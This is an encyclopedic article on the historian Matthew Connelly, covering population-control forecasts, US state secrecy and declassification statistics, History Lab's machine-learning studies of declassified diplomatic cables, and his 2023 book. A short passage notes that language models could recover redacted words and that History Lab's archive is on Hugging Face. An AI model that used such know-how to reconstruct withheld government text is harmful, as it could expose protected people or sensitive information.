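# Matthew Connelly on state secrecy, archives and existential risk

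## A historian of predicted catastrophes turns to state secrets, up to 2012

Matthew Connelly (born 1967) is a professor of international and global history at Columbia University. He writes about official secrecy and how large institutions predict catastrophe. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies risks of human extinction or of the collapse of civilisation. Connelly directed it from July 2023 to January 2025, according to CSER. He has since returned to New York, where Columbia lists him as Vice-Dean for AI Initiatives. In an interview with Glasberg (2023), *Can You Keep a Secret?*, he explained why a historian of secrecy would run CSER by saying that secrecy can weaken the ability to predict new threats and prepare for them. His examples were the secrecy around the development of nuclear weapons and around some AI research today.

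### Forecasts of overpopulation, and what governments did with them

Connelly once believed the kind of forecast he later attacked. As a graduate student at Yale, he wrote an article with his mentor, the historian Paul Kennedy, asking whether growing numbers of poor people would overwhelm the West and calling for more aid, especially for contraception. Research for a book on the subject unsettled him. In *More or Less?*, a talk at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, Connelly (2008) recalled finding that writers across the political spectrum had given similar warnings decades earlier, and that many had gone on to recommend coercion.

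The book was *Fatal Misconception: The Struggle to Control World Population* (2008). Helen Epstein, reviewing it that year in The New York Review of Books, wrote that until the late 1940s most demographers expected birth rates in poor countries to fall without special programmes, as incomes, schooling and cities grew. Around 1950 they began to forecast economic chaos and wars over food instead. Foundations, academics and aid agencies came to treat population growth as an emergency, and they measured success by counting sterilisations and contraceptive devices. Local officials had quotas, and some filled them by force. The forecasts reached a mass public through *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. They also influenced foreign policy. President Lyndon Johnson used food aid to press India to meet its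 family-planning targets while famine threatened the country.

India is the best-documented case. During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled by decree, officials made sterilisation a condition for land allocations, irrigation water, electricity, rickshaw licences and medical care. Epstein's review quotes a Swedish diplomat whose remark Connelly had found. The diplomat, who toured a joint Swedish and World Bank programme, conceded that stories of young men "more or less dragged to the sterilization premises" were too often true. In his talk, Connelly said there were a million sterilisations a month in 1976. He added that the World Bank and the International Planned Parenthood Federation increased their funding when they heard of clashes between protesters and the police and army, and that the bank's president, Robert McNamara, flew in to commend the government.

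The donors had been warned. Manela (2009), in *Reconceiving International History*, a long review of the book, recounts that in 1971 a Gujarat official boasted of 223,060 sterilisations in sixty days. The federation reported at the time that India was "going wild" on sterilisation camps and advised ending support for the programme.

Manela thought Connelly gave the international movement too much weight, which casts doubt on how much of this the forecasts caused. India included family planning in its first five-year plan in 1952, when the foreign network was only taking shape. China launched the most coercive programme of all with few international connections, when the movement abroad was already in decline. National leaders had their own reasons for wanting to shape their nations. This is a fair criticism of the larger thesis. But people who believed they faced a planetary emergency still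 kept funding population programmes after they had evidence of force, and that narrower point remains uncomfortable for anyone interested in catastrophe forecasting.

Connelly also argued that the coercion was unnecessary. He compared large countries whose governments had pushed hard to lower fertility, such as China, India and Indonesia, with large countries whose governments had made little effort, such as Brazil, Turkey and Algeria. Fertility fell steeply in both groups, and women's access to schooling predicted the decline better than government effort did. The comparison cannot show that contraceptive services had no effect, because private doctors and charities supplied contraceptives in some countries that had no active state programme, as Robert Engelman of the Worldwatch Institute pointed out to him that September. But it is strong evidence against the claim that only compulsion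 could have worked.

The objection that drew most attention concerned family planning today. In *Matthew Connelly: Says backers of family planning made terrible mistakes*, an excerpt from his 2008 review for *The New York Times*, the columnist Nicholas Kristof accepted that population planners had made grievous mistakes and had kept quiet for too long about forced sterilisation. But he wrote that they had learned from those mistakes and were now saving vast numbers of lives. He argued that one could write an equally withering history of medicine by dwelling on the doctors who bled and infected their patients. Kristof feared that opponents of family planning would seize on the book, and that women in poor countries would suffer a second time if the past tarnished today's organisations.

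In his reply, Connelly distinguished coercion from reproductive choice. He supports contraception and legal abortion because they let women decide for themselves. If the case for them is instead that there are too many people, he argued, it no longer holds wherever a government decides that it has too few, and that government can withdraw the same services to raise the birth rate. He expected forecasts of population decline to tempt states to do this. He also thought the movement's silence about its history sustained the suspicion of a hidden agenda.

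Epstein took a position somewhere between them. Most programmes were not coercive, and she thought Connelly dwelt on the ones that were and said too little about the benefits of contraception. But she blamed the programmes, not Connelly, for giving the religious right its arguments, and the timing supports her. After the elections of November 1994, a new Republican majority in Congress cut the US family-planning aid budget by 35 per cent. The abuses were already well known by then, and *Fatal Misconception* was not published until fourteen years later.

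### The Hertog summers

Ehrlich and Connelly argued directly in a September 2008 round table, published as Salon's *Do we need population control?* Ehrlich warned that civilisation might collapse. He asked Connelly to suppose that every woman wanted four children, and that this would bring down civilisation and kill seven billion people. Would it still be ethical to help them? Connelly said that parents would make their own choices whatever he told them, and that attempts to manipulate them had pernicious results, such as the surplus of boys in China. That is a good practical answer, but it does not settle the moral question. The same question arises with existential risk, where the feared event has no precedent and the stakes, if the forecast is right, can seem to justify almost anything. Later, when Ehrlich insisted that the planet's life-support systems were close to collapse, Connelly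 answered that "you can't use the future for evidence", and that Ehrlich had been doing so for forty years.

From 2009 to 2013 Connelly directed the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, a summer research programme at Columbia on the history and future of planetary threats, funded by the philanthropist Roger Hertog. Each summer he and a specialist taught a course on one threat. He taught the first, on nuclear proliferation, in 2010 with Francis Gavin of the University of Texas. In 2011 he taught pandemics with Stephen Morse, an epidemiologist at Columbia, as reported in Columbia News' *FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg Opens Global Health Speaker Series*. In 2012 he taught religious violence and apocalyptic movements with Monica Toft of Harvard. He taught the last course, on climate change, with the historian James Fleming of Colby College. Columbia News' *Hertog Program Delves Into History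 of Climate Change* reported that it had sixteen students from fourteen universities.

The method borrowed from the laboratory sciences, where a team divides up a problem too big for one person. Friedman's *Our Nuclear Summer* (2010) describes how students took a three-week course in nuclear strategy and historical analysis, then spent eight weeks on original research. They visited archives, interviewed former officials and pooled what they found in a shared electronic archive. Boston University's *Call for Applications* (2012) shows that by 2012 the programme ended with a crisis simulation, after which each participant had four weeks to write an article-length paper.

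One undergraduate, Will Leonard, wanted to know why President Jimmy Carter, who took office hoping to shrink the world's nuclear stockpile, ended up deploying 572 new missiles to Western Europe. Historians generally held that Carter's advisers feared an imminent war with the Soviet Union. Leonard read meeting transcripts at the Carter library, phoned the former national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and interviewed Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron. Both men told him they had never seriously feared such a war in those years, and that the missiles were mainly meant to placate allies and gain leverage in arms talks. Officials' accounts of their own decisions thirty years later are not fully reliable, which is one reason to want the documents as well.

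Connelly wrote *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'* (2012) for *The American Historical Review* with nine co-authors, including Leonard, Micki Kaufman and Taunton Paine. Nobody had ever fought a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so American planners could not rely on experience. They used intelligence estimates, scenarios, simulations and technology forecasts, which the article calls "prevision". In its summary, the American Historical Association linked these assessments to the huge and expensive arsenal that the United States then built. The forecasts were often badly wrong. Analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and decades later they failed to imagine the end of the Cold War. Connelly and his students still judged the work invaluable, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about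 nuclear war* (2013). He therefore did not object to thinking about disasters in advance, though he was much harsher on the population forecasters.

According to CSER, Connelly himself joined a multi-disciplinary team that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure for the Department of Homeland Security.

### How the United States makes and releases secrets

Historians of nuclear strategy depend on the records governments choose to release, and the US system for releasing them is slow.

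Classification starts when an official with "original classification authority" decides that releasing information could reasonably be expected to harm national security. The official labels the information "Confidential" if the expected harm is damage, "Secret" if it is serious damage and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave damage. Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority may make this decision. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the system.

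Far more people do the everyday marking, which officials call derivative classification. An employee who writes a new document using information that is already secret, or that a classification guide lists as secret, must carry the marking over. In fiscal 2016 agencies made 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one, according to figures relayed in infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). Much therefore depends on the guides, but when the oversight office examined nine of them in fiscal 2024, it found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or were so loosely written that they left the decision to the user. A cautious employee with a vague guide could easily end up overclassifying, that is, marking records secret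 when their release would do no real harm.

To read a classified file, a person needs a security clearance for its level and a need to know, meaning a job that requires that particular information. This limits how much any one spy or leaker can take and how many insiders can notice that a classification marking makes no sense.

Declassification, the official decision to release a secret record, has a nominal deadline of 25 years. The process is called automatic declassification, but someone has to look at each page, because agencies may hold back information that falls under approved exemptions, and a page that contains another agency's secrets may have to go to that agency as well. Members of the public can also ask for particular records, under the Freedom of Information Act or through a procedure called mandatory declassification review, and the same small workforce also has to handle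 those requests. Even famous records are delayed. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board was still asking for the release of a 7,000-word summary of what presidential briefings said about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Connelly and Richard Immerman, a historian at Temple University, raised the problem publicly in *What Hillary Clinton's Emails Really Reveal*, a *New York Times* op-ed of 4 March 2015 noted in the American Historical Association's *Members Pen Op-Ed in New York Times on Electronic Records Management* (2015). They wrote that the government declassified more than 200 million pages a year in the late 1990s, but that by 2015 the figure had stagnated at around 30 million, although the volume of classified data had grown enormously. Official counts allow a rough check of these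 figures. The first two rows below come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2003* and *Report to the President 2004*.

| Fiscal year | Pages declassified | Derivative classification decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 43.1 million | 14.0 million | Information Security Oversight Office |
| 2004 | 28.4 million | 15.3 million | Information Security Oversight Office |
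| 2016 | 43.9 million | 55.2 million | infoDOCKET |

These figures support the op-ed's order of magnitude, but the drop had already happened by 2003, and output since then has risen and fallen without a clear trend. The late 1990s may also be an unusually high baseline, because an executive order that took effect in October 1995 set agencies to work reviewing old records. The Information Security Oversight Office later estimated that they had reviewed 1.4 billion pages from that month on. The growth in new secrets looks dramatic, if agencies counted in the same way throughout. But a "decision" can cover a memo or a thick report, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the size of the backlog.

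Connelly told Glasberg that about 2,000 people review records, one page at a time, while millions of people with clearances produce new classified data every day. The official total for fiscal 2024 is lower, at 1,384 full-time equivalents, though that figure measures hours worked rather than the number of people. Of these, 539 handled freedom-of-information requests and only 390 worked on automatic declassification. In fiscal 2016 agencies reviewed 102 million pages and released 43 per cent of them. At that volume, 2,000 reviewers would each have had to review about 200 pages every working day.

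Those were mostly paper records, and e-mail records were still to come. Connelly has said that once he saw the review system breaking down, he went to computer scientists and statisticians at Columbia to find out whether algorithms could do some of the reading.

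## Machine learning on declassified records, 2012–2022

When the State Department withholds a diplomatic cable, a message between the department and one of its embassies, it leaves a stub in the public file with the date and subject, and sometimes the sender and recipient. Historians mostly ignore stubs because a single one contains very little information. In the autumn of 2012, Connelly obtained about 250,000 of them in electronic form. He recruited David Madigan, a Columbia statistician, and several computer scientists to look for patterns, and they called the project the Declassification Engine.

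The word "boulder" appeared on thousands of the stubs. According to Columbia Magazine's *The Ghost Files*, Connelly concluded that it referred to Operation Boulder, a Nixon-era programme in which officials spied on Arab Americans and scrutinised visa applicants with Arab-sounding names. Reviewers often released papers about the programme until April 2002, when the releases almost stopped. Connelly wondered whether the Bush administration wanted to avoid comparisons with its own no-fly list, though he admitted he had no conclusive evidence. The drop may also have more ordinary explanations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government told reviewers to be more cautious about old documents in general, and visa files are full of personal details, a common reason for withholding a record.

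### Guessing at redacted words

*The Declassification Engine*, the Brown Institute's description of a 2013–14 grant, says the project also aimed to find out whether software could predict the words that censors had blacked out. A program trained on enough released documents might rank the words most likely to lie under a redaction. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the government isn’t telling us* (2013) called the idea "legally tenuous".

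Diaz (2023), in *FROM THE PAGE*, published the preface to Connelly's later book, which describes a meeting at a large foundation he had asked for funding. The foundation had hired several lawyers, including a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, to work out whether the government could prosecute him under the Espionage Act. They asked what would happen if his team exposed covert operatives or helped someone build a nuclear weapon. Columbia's lawyer replied that prosecutors would have to prove that someone possessed classified information, and these documents had been declassified. The foundation's side answered that a computer, unlike any historian, could absorb hundreds of thousands of documents and rank every word in them.

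Connelly told the meeting that guessing redacted words was beyond the project's scope. The lawyers had some reason to raise the issue, given the Brown Institute's description. The foundation approved the grant, then demanded that everyone on the team, including student volunteers, sign permanent non-disclosure agreements. Connelly thought nobody would join on those terms. The MacArthur Foundation was less worried, and he used its grant to create History Lab.

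Some of his colleagues at Columbia worried that the project might make the government more secretive. David Pozen, a law professor, thought it would help people write better freedom-of-information requests, but he feared that officials who saw academics cracking redactions would withhold whole documents instead of releasing redacted ones. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who chaired the CIA's Historical Review Panel, expected some reviewers to work more slowly. He said the agency kept its main digital collection of declassified records off the internet partly to prevent data mining. Officials had an argument ready for such restrictions, often called the mosaic theory. If one released document mentions a café, another a waiter and a third a street, a computer could put them together to identify an informant.

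The team held off while a steering committee of historians, computer scientists and security experts considered the question. Meanwhile, it studied the kinds of passages that censors remove. Alexander Rush, a doctoral student, wrote software that finds different versions of the same document, so that researchers can see what one reviewer blacked out and a later one restored. Passages about Mohammad Mosaddegh, the Iranian leader whom the CIA helped to overthrow, turned up often. With this method, historians can learn most of what they want to know about official secrecy from text the government has already released.

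### How a cable becomes data

History Lab's archive grew to nearly five million documents. The lab's *Database Guide* counts 3,214,293 records from the State Department's Central Foreign Policy Files, 935,716 from the CIA's online reading room and 209,046 from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American diplomacy. Smaller collections include Hillary Clinton's e-mails as secretary of state, transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls and NATO papers. Connelly told Glasberg that gathering and cleaning the data took up most of the lab's first decade. The CIA documents, for example, are scans, and the lab's *Collections* warns that the text software extracts from them varies in quality.

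The cables are much easier to work with because the State Department began storing them electronically in 1973. They also come with metadata giving each message's sender, recipient, date, classification and subject codes, known as TAGS, such as "VS" for South Vietnam and "SHUM" for human rights.

A learning program takes each cable as a fixed-length list of numbers. The usual method at the time was the "bag of words", which counts how often each word in a chosen vocabulary occurs and ignores word order. If the vocabulary were "missile, visa, embargo, meat", a cable that mentioned missiles twice and an embargo once would become (2, 0, 1, 0). The list can also include metadata, such as a number for each subject code. Logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the cable is secret. In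 training, the program adjusts the weights until its probabilities fit the markings that officials chose.

### Could a program recognise a state secret?

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), by Souza, Coelho and colleagues, including Connelly, tested machine learning on 981,083 cables from the 1970s. Officials had marked 368,043 of them Unclassified, 280,251 Limited Official Use, 270,477 Confidential and 62,312 Secret; none were Top Secret. The researchers used only information that existed before a cable was sent: the message, subject line, keywords, TAGS, sender, recipient and responsible office. They compared twelve learning methods and combined seven of them in a weighted vote. They repeatedly trained the program on part of the collection and tested it on the rest.

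The results depended on which cables the researchers counted as secret. The table's last column gives the share of the remaining cables that the program wrongly flagged as secret.

| Markings counted as secret | Secret cables found | Flags that were right | Other cables wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential, Secret | 90% | 89% | 19% |
| Confidential, Secret | 78% | 84% | 8% |
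| Secret only | 62% | 80% | 1% |
| Confidential, Secret (Limited Official Use left out of the test) | 92% | 93% | 6% |

The paper's headline claim, that algorithms can find 90 per cent of classified cables with under 11 per cent false positives, comes from the first row. The 11 per cent is the share of *flagged* cables that were unclassified. Anyone planning to use such a system needs to know the share of *unclassified* cables that the program flagged, which was 19 per cent.

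The results are also easier to judge against a program that treats every cable the same. In the first test 62 per cent of the cables had a restrictive marking, so a program that flagged everything would find all of them and be wrong 38 per cent of the time. A program using only the sender and recipient found 95 per cent of the marked cables, but a third of the cables it flagged were unmarked, which is hardly better than flagging everything. The full classifier clearly did better. In the third test it was 97 per cent accurate overall, but a program that flagged nothing would have been 94 per cent accurate.

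Much of the trouble came from the label Limited Official Use, which, unlike Secret and Confidential, had no official definition. Performance improved a lot once the researchers left it out.

Still, the markings were far from random. The words of a message were the most useful single feature for predicting secrecy, and the topics were mostly the expected ones. About 93 per cent of the cables sent to Washington from the strategic arms talks were Secret, compared with 5 of the 4,213 with the keyword "meats". Officials marked 15 per cent of cables about Middle Eastern countries Secret, but only 2 per cent of those about Latin America. A cable's date hardly helped with prediction. President Carter promised an open foreign policy, but the proportion of secret cables in his first two years was about the same as under Kissinger.

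Souza and colleagues also examined cables whose metadata survived but whose text was missing from the database. Secret cables were more than three times as likely to be missing as Unclassified or Limited Official Use cables. One gap covers the first half of December 1975, when President Ford and Kissinger met President Suharto in Jakarta and approved his plan to conquer East Timor. The conspicuous gaps end with Kissinger's term. The National Archives has said that the State Department lost some text while moving data between systems and that someone intentionally deleted some telegrams. The researchers cautioned that they could not establish a motive from the data.

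### Whose mistakes?

When the researchers read the cables that the program had got "wrong", they found that many of the mistakes were human. Hundreds of cables listed as unclassified in the metadata had in fact been classified. One, about Japanese sensitivity over American inspection of a nuclear facility, contained the word "confidential" in its text. In another case, the department had received a secret report on ceasefire talks in Lebanon and forwarded it to another post as unclassified. Some cables had no clerical error but looked badly underclassified, such as a confidential informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. Officials had also marked as Secret a cable about hotel reservations for two visitors to Cairo. It may have been overclassified, but the visitors could have been on a sensitive mission, which a word count cannot show.

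The team then removed the markings from misclassified cables and showed them to two experts, who were more likely to agree with the algorithm than with the original official. This result is suggestive, but the panel was small and the paper gives no agreement rate.

A program trained on officials' markings can correct some of their mistakes, because random slips partly cancel out over a million cables. The program can therefore learn the general habit and spot a departure from it. But it will also learn mistakes that officials make consistently. If diplomats at one embassy routinely mark harmless gossip Secret, the program will learn to classify gossip from that embassy as secret, and the test will count this as a success. When the program correctly flags a sensitive cable that an official forgot to mark, the test counts an error. The scores therefore measure agreement with officials, and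 nobody knew how often officials agreed with one another. Souza and colleagues complained that the government had never published a controlled experiment on this in 75 years of creating official secrets.

They proposed a system that would suggest a classification for each new message and require senders who disagreed to override it manually. They thought the system would correct itself over time, but it would do so only if someone independently checked a sample. Otherwise, officials who accepted the default would be feeding the program's own guesses back to it as training data.

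### A worked example

Connelly wanted software to pick out the risky records for human review and release the rest without it. Suppose an archive holds 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are sensitive, and the classifier performs as in the first row of the table. It finds 900 of the sensitive records and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 18,810 of the 99,000 harmless records, or 19 per cent.

Reviewers would receive 19,710 flagged records, and fewer than 5 per cent of them would be sensitive. In the original test 89 per cent of flags were right. The classifier is the same, but sensitive records are now much rarer:

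share of flags that are right = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.19 × 0.99) ≈ 0.046

The other 80,290 records would go out unread, including the 100 missed ones, about one in 800. Most people would accept that risk if the missed records held only unflattering remarks about a dead ambassador, but not if one held a usable weapon design, and the error rate would be the same in both cases. Lowering the threshold for flagging a record would reduce the misses but add false alarms. The rates in the table's last row would give 80 misses and 5,940 false alarms, which is better but still too many misses for automatic release of anything dangerous. Either version could save a great deal of work if it were used to decide what people should read first.

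Real performance could differ a lot from this. The classifier learned what officials marked in the 1970s, whereas a reviewer has to decide what is still harmful decades later. It also trained only on cables that the government had released in full, so it had no examples of text that reviewers still withhold. But human reviewers make mistakes too. Connelly mentions in his preface that sniper manuals and recipes for high explosives ended up on the open shelves of the National Archives. Without a measured human error rate, it is hard to say whether 100 misses would be worse than the existing system.

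### Do people know when they are living through history?

Rare cases caused the same difficulty in a study closer to Connelly's earlier interest in prediction. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can know an event's historical significance at the time, because it depends on what happens afterwards. He thought that even an "ideal chronicler" who knew everything up to the present could not know it.

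Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tested this on 1,952,029 State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. They used the 1,723 cables chosen by the editors of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, fewer than one in a thousand, to represent the judgement of later historians. They represented opinion at the time with a score built from 22 pieces of metadata, including secrecy, urgency and "Cherokee", a label for messages that needed the attention of the president or secretary of state. Two historians familiar with the period chose the weights, so the score only approximates what the diplomats thought.

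In a sample where the editors had chosen half the cables, the score separated the chosen cables from the rest well. In the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring.

To predict the editors' choices as well as they could, the researchers then trained boosted decision trees on the metadata and topics of the cables from 1973–78. This method adds many small decision rules one after another to reduce the remaining error. They tested the program on about 321,650 cables from 1979, of which the editors had chosen 168. The diplomats' score flagged 770 cables, 17 of them correctly. The program flagged 200, 27 of them correctly, but still missed the other 141 that the editors had chosen.

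Some of the program's 173 false alarms were probably reasonable choices, since 83 were about the same subjects as cables it had correctly picked, and editors who want only one document on a negotiation will leave out the others. Among the chosen cables it missed, one of the lowest-scoring was about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable was unclassified and administrative, and the volumes for those years contain no other like it. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights, largely because of what happened later, which illustrates Danto's point.

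The study is good evidence that markings made at the time are a poor guide to which cables historians will select. It is weaker evidence about history in general, since it relies on one group of editors who could not have read every cable, and Risi and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested how far scholars agree. Picking out significant cables is also different from forecasting a disaster. Risi and colleagues suggested using their model as an "artificial archivist". A version tuned to miss fewer cables might find more than 80 per cent of those the editors chose, though with more false alarms, and leave historians far fewer cables to read.

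### Bursts in the cable traffic

Another way to find important events is to look for sudden increases in traffic. In *Mining Events with Declassified Diplomatic Documents* (*The Annals of Applied Statistics*, 2017), Gao, Goetz, Connelly and colleagues calculated the share of each day's cables that carried a given subject code. They fitted a stepped line to each series and penalized each step, so the line changed level only when traffic changed enough to outweigh the penalty. A "burst" was a period when the fitted share stayed above its usual level. Its strength depended on how far above that level the share was and for how long.

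The two strongest bursts came from changes in record-keeping. Archivists had apparently stopped preserving visa cables, and diplomats had stopped using a transport code, so the earlier traffic looked unusually heavy. The next ten matched real events much better. They included the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Cyprus crisis of 1974 and Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel, all of which appear in the four reference works the researchers consulted. Weaker bursts included less familiar episodes, such as a 1975 United Nations debate over the command of foreign forces in South Korea. The method is good for finding where to look, though historians still have to read the cables.

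It also struggles when two events overlap. *Spatiotemporal Clustering with Neyman-Scott Processes via Connections to Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2022) used 34,732 cables from the summer of 1976 to separate the American bicentennial from Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe, both on 4 July.

### What has changed since

These experiments predate current language models, which take account of word order and context. Such a model would very probably reproduce the markings of the 1970s better than a vote among word-counting programs, but it would still need reliable labels to identify what is actually dangerous.

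The State Department began its own trial in October 2022. Jeffery Charlston, who ran its review programme, described the work for the American Historical Association. The department trained software on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on those from 1997. These decisions were better labels than Connelly's team had, because they recorded what reviewers thought still needed protection after 25 years. Of 121,536 cables from 1998, the software marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for continued secrecy, and left 47,218 undecided.

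On the 1997 cables, the software matched human reviewers in 99.29 per cent of its decisions to release and 81.43 per cent of its decisions to withhold. If the first rate held for 1998, human reviewers would have withheld about 500 of the cables it marked for release. Charlston wrote that people were confirming the results and would continue to make the final decisions, and that the process had cut labour by more than 60 per cent. The software had difficulty with other agencies' secrets, and e-mail would be harder to review than cables because it has attachments and lacks structure.

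By June 2024 the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume for human review by 80 per cent, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). Federal News Network reported that development cost about $400,000. The software resembles the system Connelly had called for a decade earlier, in which software would sort records and people would check the output.

History Lab has also turned to language models to search records that are already public. History Lab (2025) launched an assistant that answers plain-English questions using passages it retrieves from more than five million documents. About 300 people used it in a six-month pilot. The launch announcement includes no accuracy figures, so a careful researcher would check its answers against the documents.

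Language models have also revived the idea of recovering redacted text, which had worried the foundation's lawyers. *Using LLMs to Unredact Text* (Schneier, 2024) covers the idea, and one reader there suggested making every redaction a standard length to hinder the models for a while. Anyone trying it now has far more material than Connelly's team had in 2013, because History Lab has put its archive on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models.

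## The Declassification Engine and the case against excessive secrecy, 2023

Connelly brought his research on secrecy together in *The Declassification Engine: What History Reveals About America's Top Secrets* (2023). It came out weeks after the news that President Biden's lawyers had found classified papers among his files, so it got more attention than a book about archives usually would. Patrick Radden Keefe reviewed it in *Foreign Affairs*, and Travis Stolz in the CIA's journal. Kaeten Mistry's *The Past, Present, and Future of Government Secrecy* (2024) reviewed it in *Diplomatic History*.

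Connelly argues that the United States kept few secrets for its first 150 years, then held on to its wartime secrecy after 1945 because officials found it useful for hiding mistakes and crimes. In his view, officials now classify so much that they cannot protect the small part that is dangerous to release. They are also destroying records that historians will need, or never writing them.

Despite its title, The Declassification Engine is mostly ordinary narrative history. Connelly told Glasberg that the book was the direct result of History Lab's projects, and some chapters include experiments on declassified documents, but his full endnotes mostly cite archival papers and other historians. Terence Check, a government cybersecurity lawyer who reviewed the book for The Cipher Brief in a personal capacity, thought publishers had fallen for the magic of "AI". He thought that many of the conclusions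 were only loosely connected to the data science and that one chapter had no experiment. He also asked whether relying on a few declassified collections might skew the results, just as training a facial recognition program only on mugshots can bias it.

Check is right about the balance, though an argument based on archives can be sound without using an algorithm. He also complained that readers could not easily trace the sources. History Lab's *Declassification Engine* page now links to the longer endnotes, which partly resolves that problem.

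### From open government to routine secrecy

Connelly's case that the early American republic was open rests on narrative history. In an interview, *Why Government Secrets Keep Bursting into the Open* (Tumin, 2023), he pointed to its tiny peacetime military and lack of any intelligence-gathering apparatus. During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln published American diplomatic dispatches while other countries kept theirs in code. Connelly named as exceptions the surveillance of enslaved people and the army's use of its firepower against Native Americans in the West.

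Check's suspicion of cherry-picking has some support in the endnotes. Alexander Hamilton and John Jay defended "secrecy and despatch" in the *Federalist Papers*, and President James Polk defended secrecy while seizing land from Mexico. A safer claim is that the government was open by the standards of its time and had less to hide because it was small and had an ocean on either side. The claim that the present system is new is much stronger. History News Network's *The Surprisingly Short History of American Secrecy* dates the system to an executive order Harry Truman issued in September 1951.

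Connelly told Glennon (2022), in *What Declassified Government Documents Reveal About America's Dark Secrets*, that the government had dismantled its wartime intelligence agencies after earlier wars but kept them after 1945. His *New York Times* op-ed, *Why Do Documents Marked Secret Keep Showing Up in Strange Places?*, lists presidents who promised openness and then presided over more secrecy. Dwight Eisenhower abolished the catch-all label "restricted", but his own Defense Department found that this made little difference. Richard Nixon talked of lifting the veil of secrecy but mainly wanted to bring control of secrecy into the White House. New secrets multiplied even under Carter, Clinton and Obama, who had better reputations as reformers.

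In 2012 officials classified something about three times a second. By 2017 the government was spending $18.4 billion a year on protecting secrets, nearly double the figure five years earlier, and only around $100 million on declassification. Connelly told Glennon that this was no balance at all. The comparison is a little unfair, since guards, secure buildings and software will always cost more than reviewers. A better comparison, in the endnotes, is between spending on declassification, which fell by about half after inflation between 1997 and 2016, and the number of pages released, which fell by nearly four-fifths. Each page cost about twice as much to release, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation for the fall in releases.

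### Pearl Harbor

Connelly calls Pearl Harbor the original secret of the "dark state". He uses that phrase to distinguish his argument from talk of a "deep state" that plots against presidents. In his account, the secrecy extends to presidents themselves, who enjoy it.

President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that Japan had caught the country by surprise. Connelly told Glennon that Roosevelt and his closest advisers had known for weeks that an attack was coming and had provoked it, because Congress would not otherwise agree to enter the war. He does not believe they knew where it would come, and said that Roosevelt needed an attack but not a massacre.

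Data analysis plays a small part here. History Lab compared redacted and unredacted versions of the same papers in a commercial database and came across a 1954 memo by the diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., which Connelly used to describe the night of the attack. The evidence of provocation comes from much older sources and from the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who revived the theory that Roosevelt entered the war against Germany through the "back door" of Japan.

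One of those sources is the diary of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. In November 1941 Stimson wrote about how to manoeuvre Japan into firing the first shot without too much danger to the United States. William Langer and Everett Gleason, who wrote an early history of the period, called the wording "infelicitous". They thought Stimson meant that politics prevented the administration from heading off an attack it could see coming. The diary is good evidence that Washington expected an attack, but weak evidence that it set out to cause one. According to Connelly's own notes, the heads of the army and navy advised Roosevelt that month to avoid war and gain time.

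His complaint about incompetence is easier to defend. He told Tumin that the military had intelligence that would have alerted commanders in Hawaii, but guarded it so closely that it never reached them. The navy did send Hawaii a "war warning" on 27 November, but not the decoded messages that pointed to Pearl Harbor. Army and navy inquiries later criticised senior officials in Washington, and the government at first kept their reports secret too.

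Connelly draws broader lessons from Pearl Harbor. A president can use secrecy to take a reluctant country into war, which Connelly objects to even though he thinks the United States was right to fight. Secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need it most. And because catastrophic attacks "almost never come out of nowhere", he distrusts officials who say that nobody could have known. In his notes, he compares Pearl Harbor with August 2001, when President George W. Bush received a briefing that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States. As an example of openness working, he cites American officials' decision to publish what they knew of Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which helped Biden prepare sanctions and rally allies.

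*Can AI Really Help Solve the Problem of Overclassification?*, a critical review in The Bulwark, replied that lax secrecy had also contributed to Pearl Harbor. The codebreaker Herbert Yardley had revealed in the interwar years that Americans were reading Japanese messages. Japan then tightened its codes, which slowed the Americans down. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which Connelly cites, offers another well-known explanation, that analysts missed the real signals among a mass of misleading ones. Wider sharing alone would not have solved that problem, and might have made it worse.

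### What officials hide

Connelly's clearest example of a cover-up is the 1948 crash of an Air Force bomber that killed three civilian technicians. Their widows sued for the accident report, but the Air Force refused to release it, saying that would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force. Connelly said in Fresh Air's *Is The U.S. Gov't Designating Too Many Documents As 'Classified'?* (2023) that when the report finally came out, it contained no real secrets but a good deal about negligence. The plane was not airworthy, and nobody had briefed the technicians on emergency procedures.

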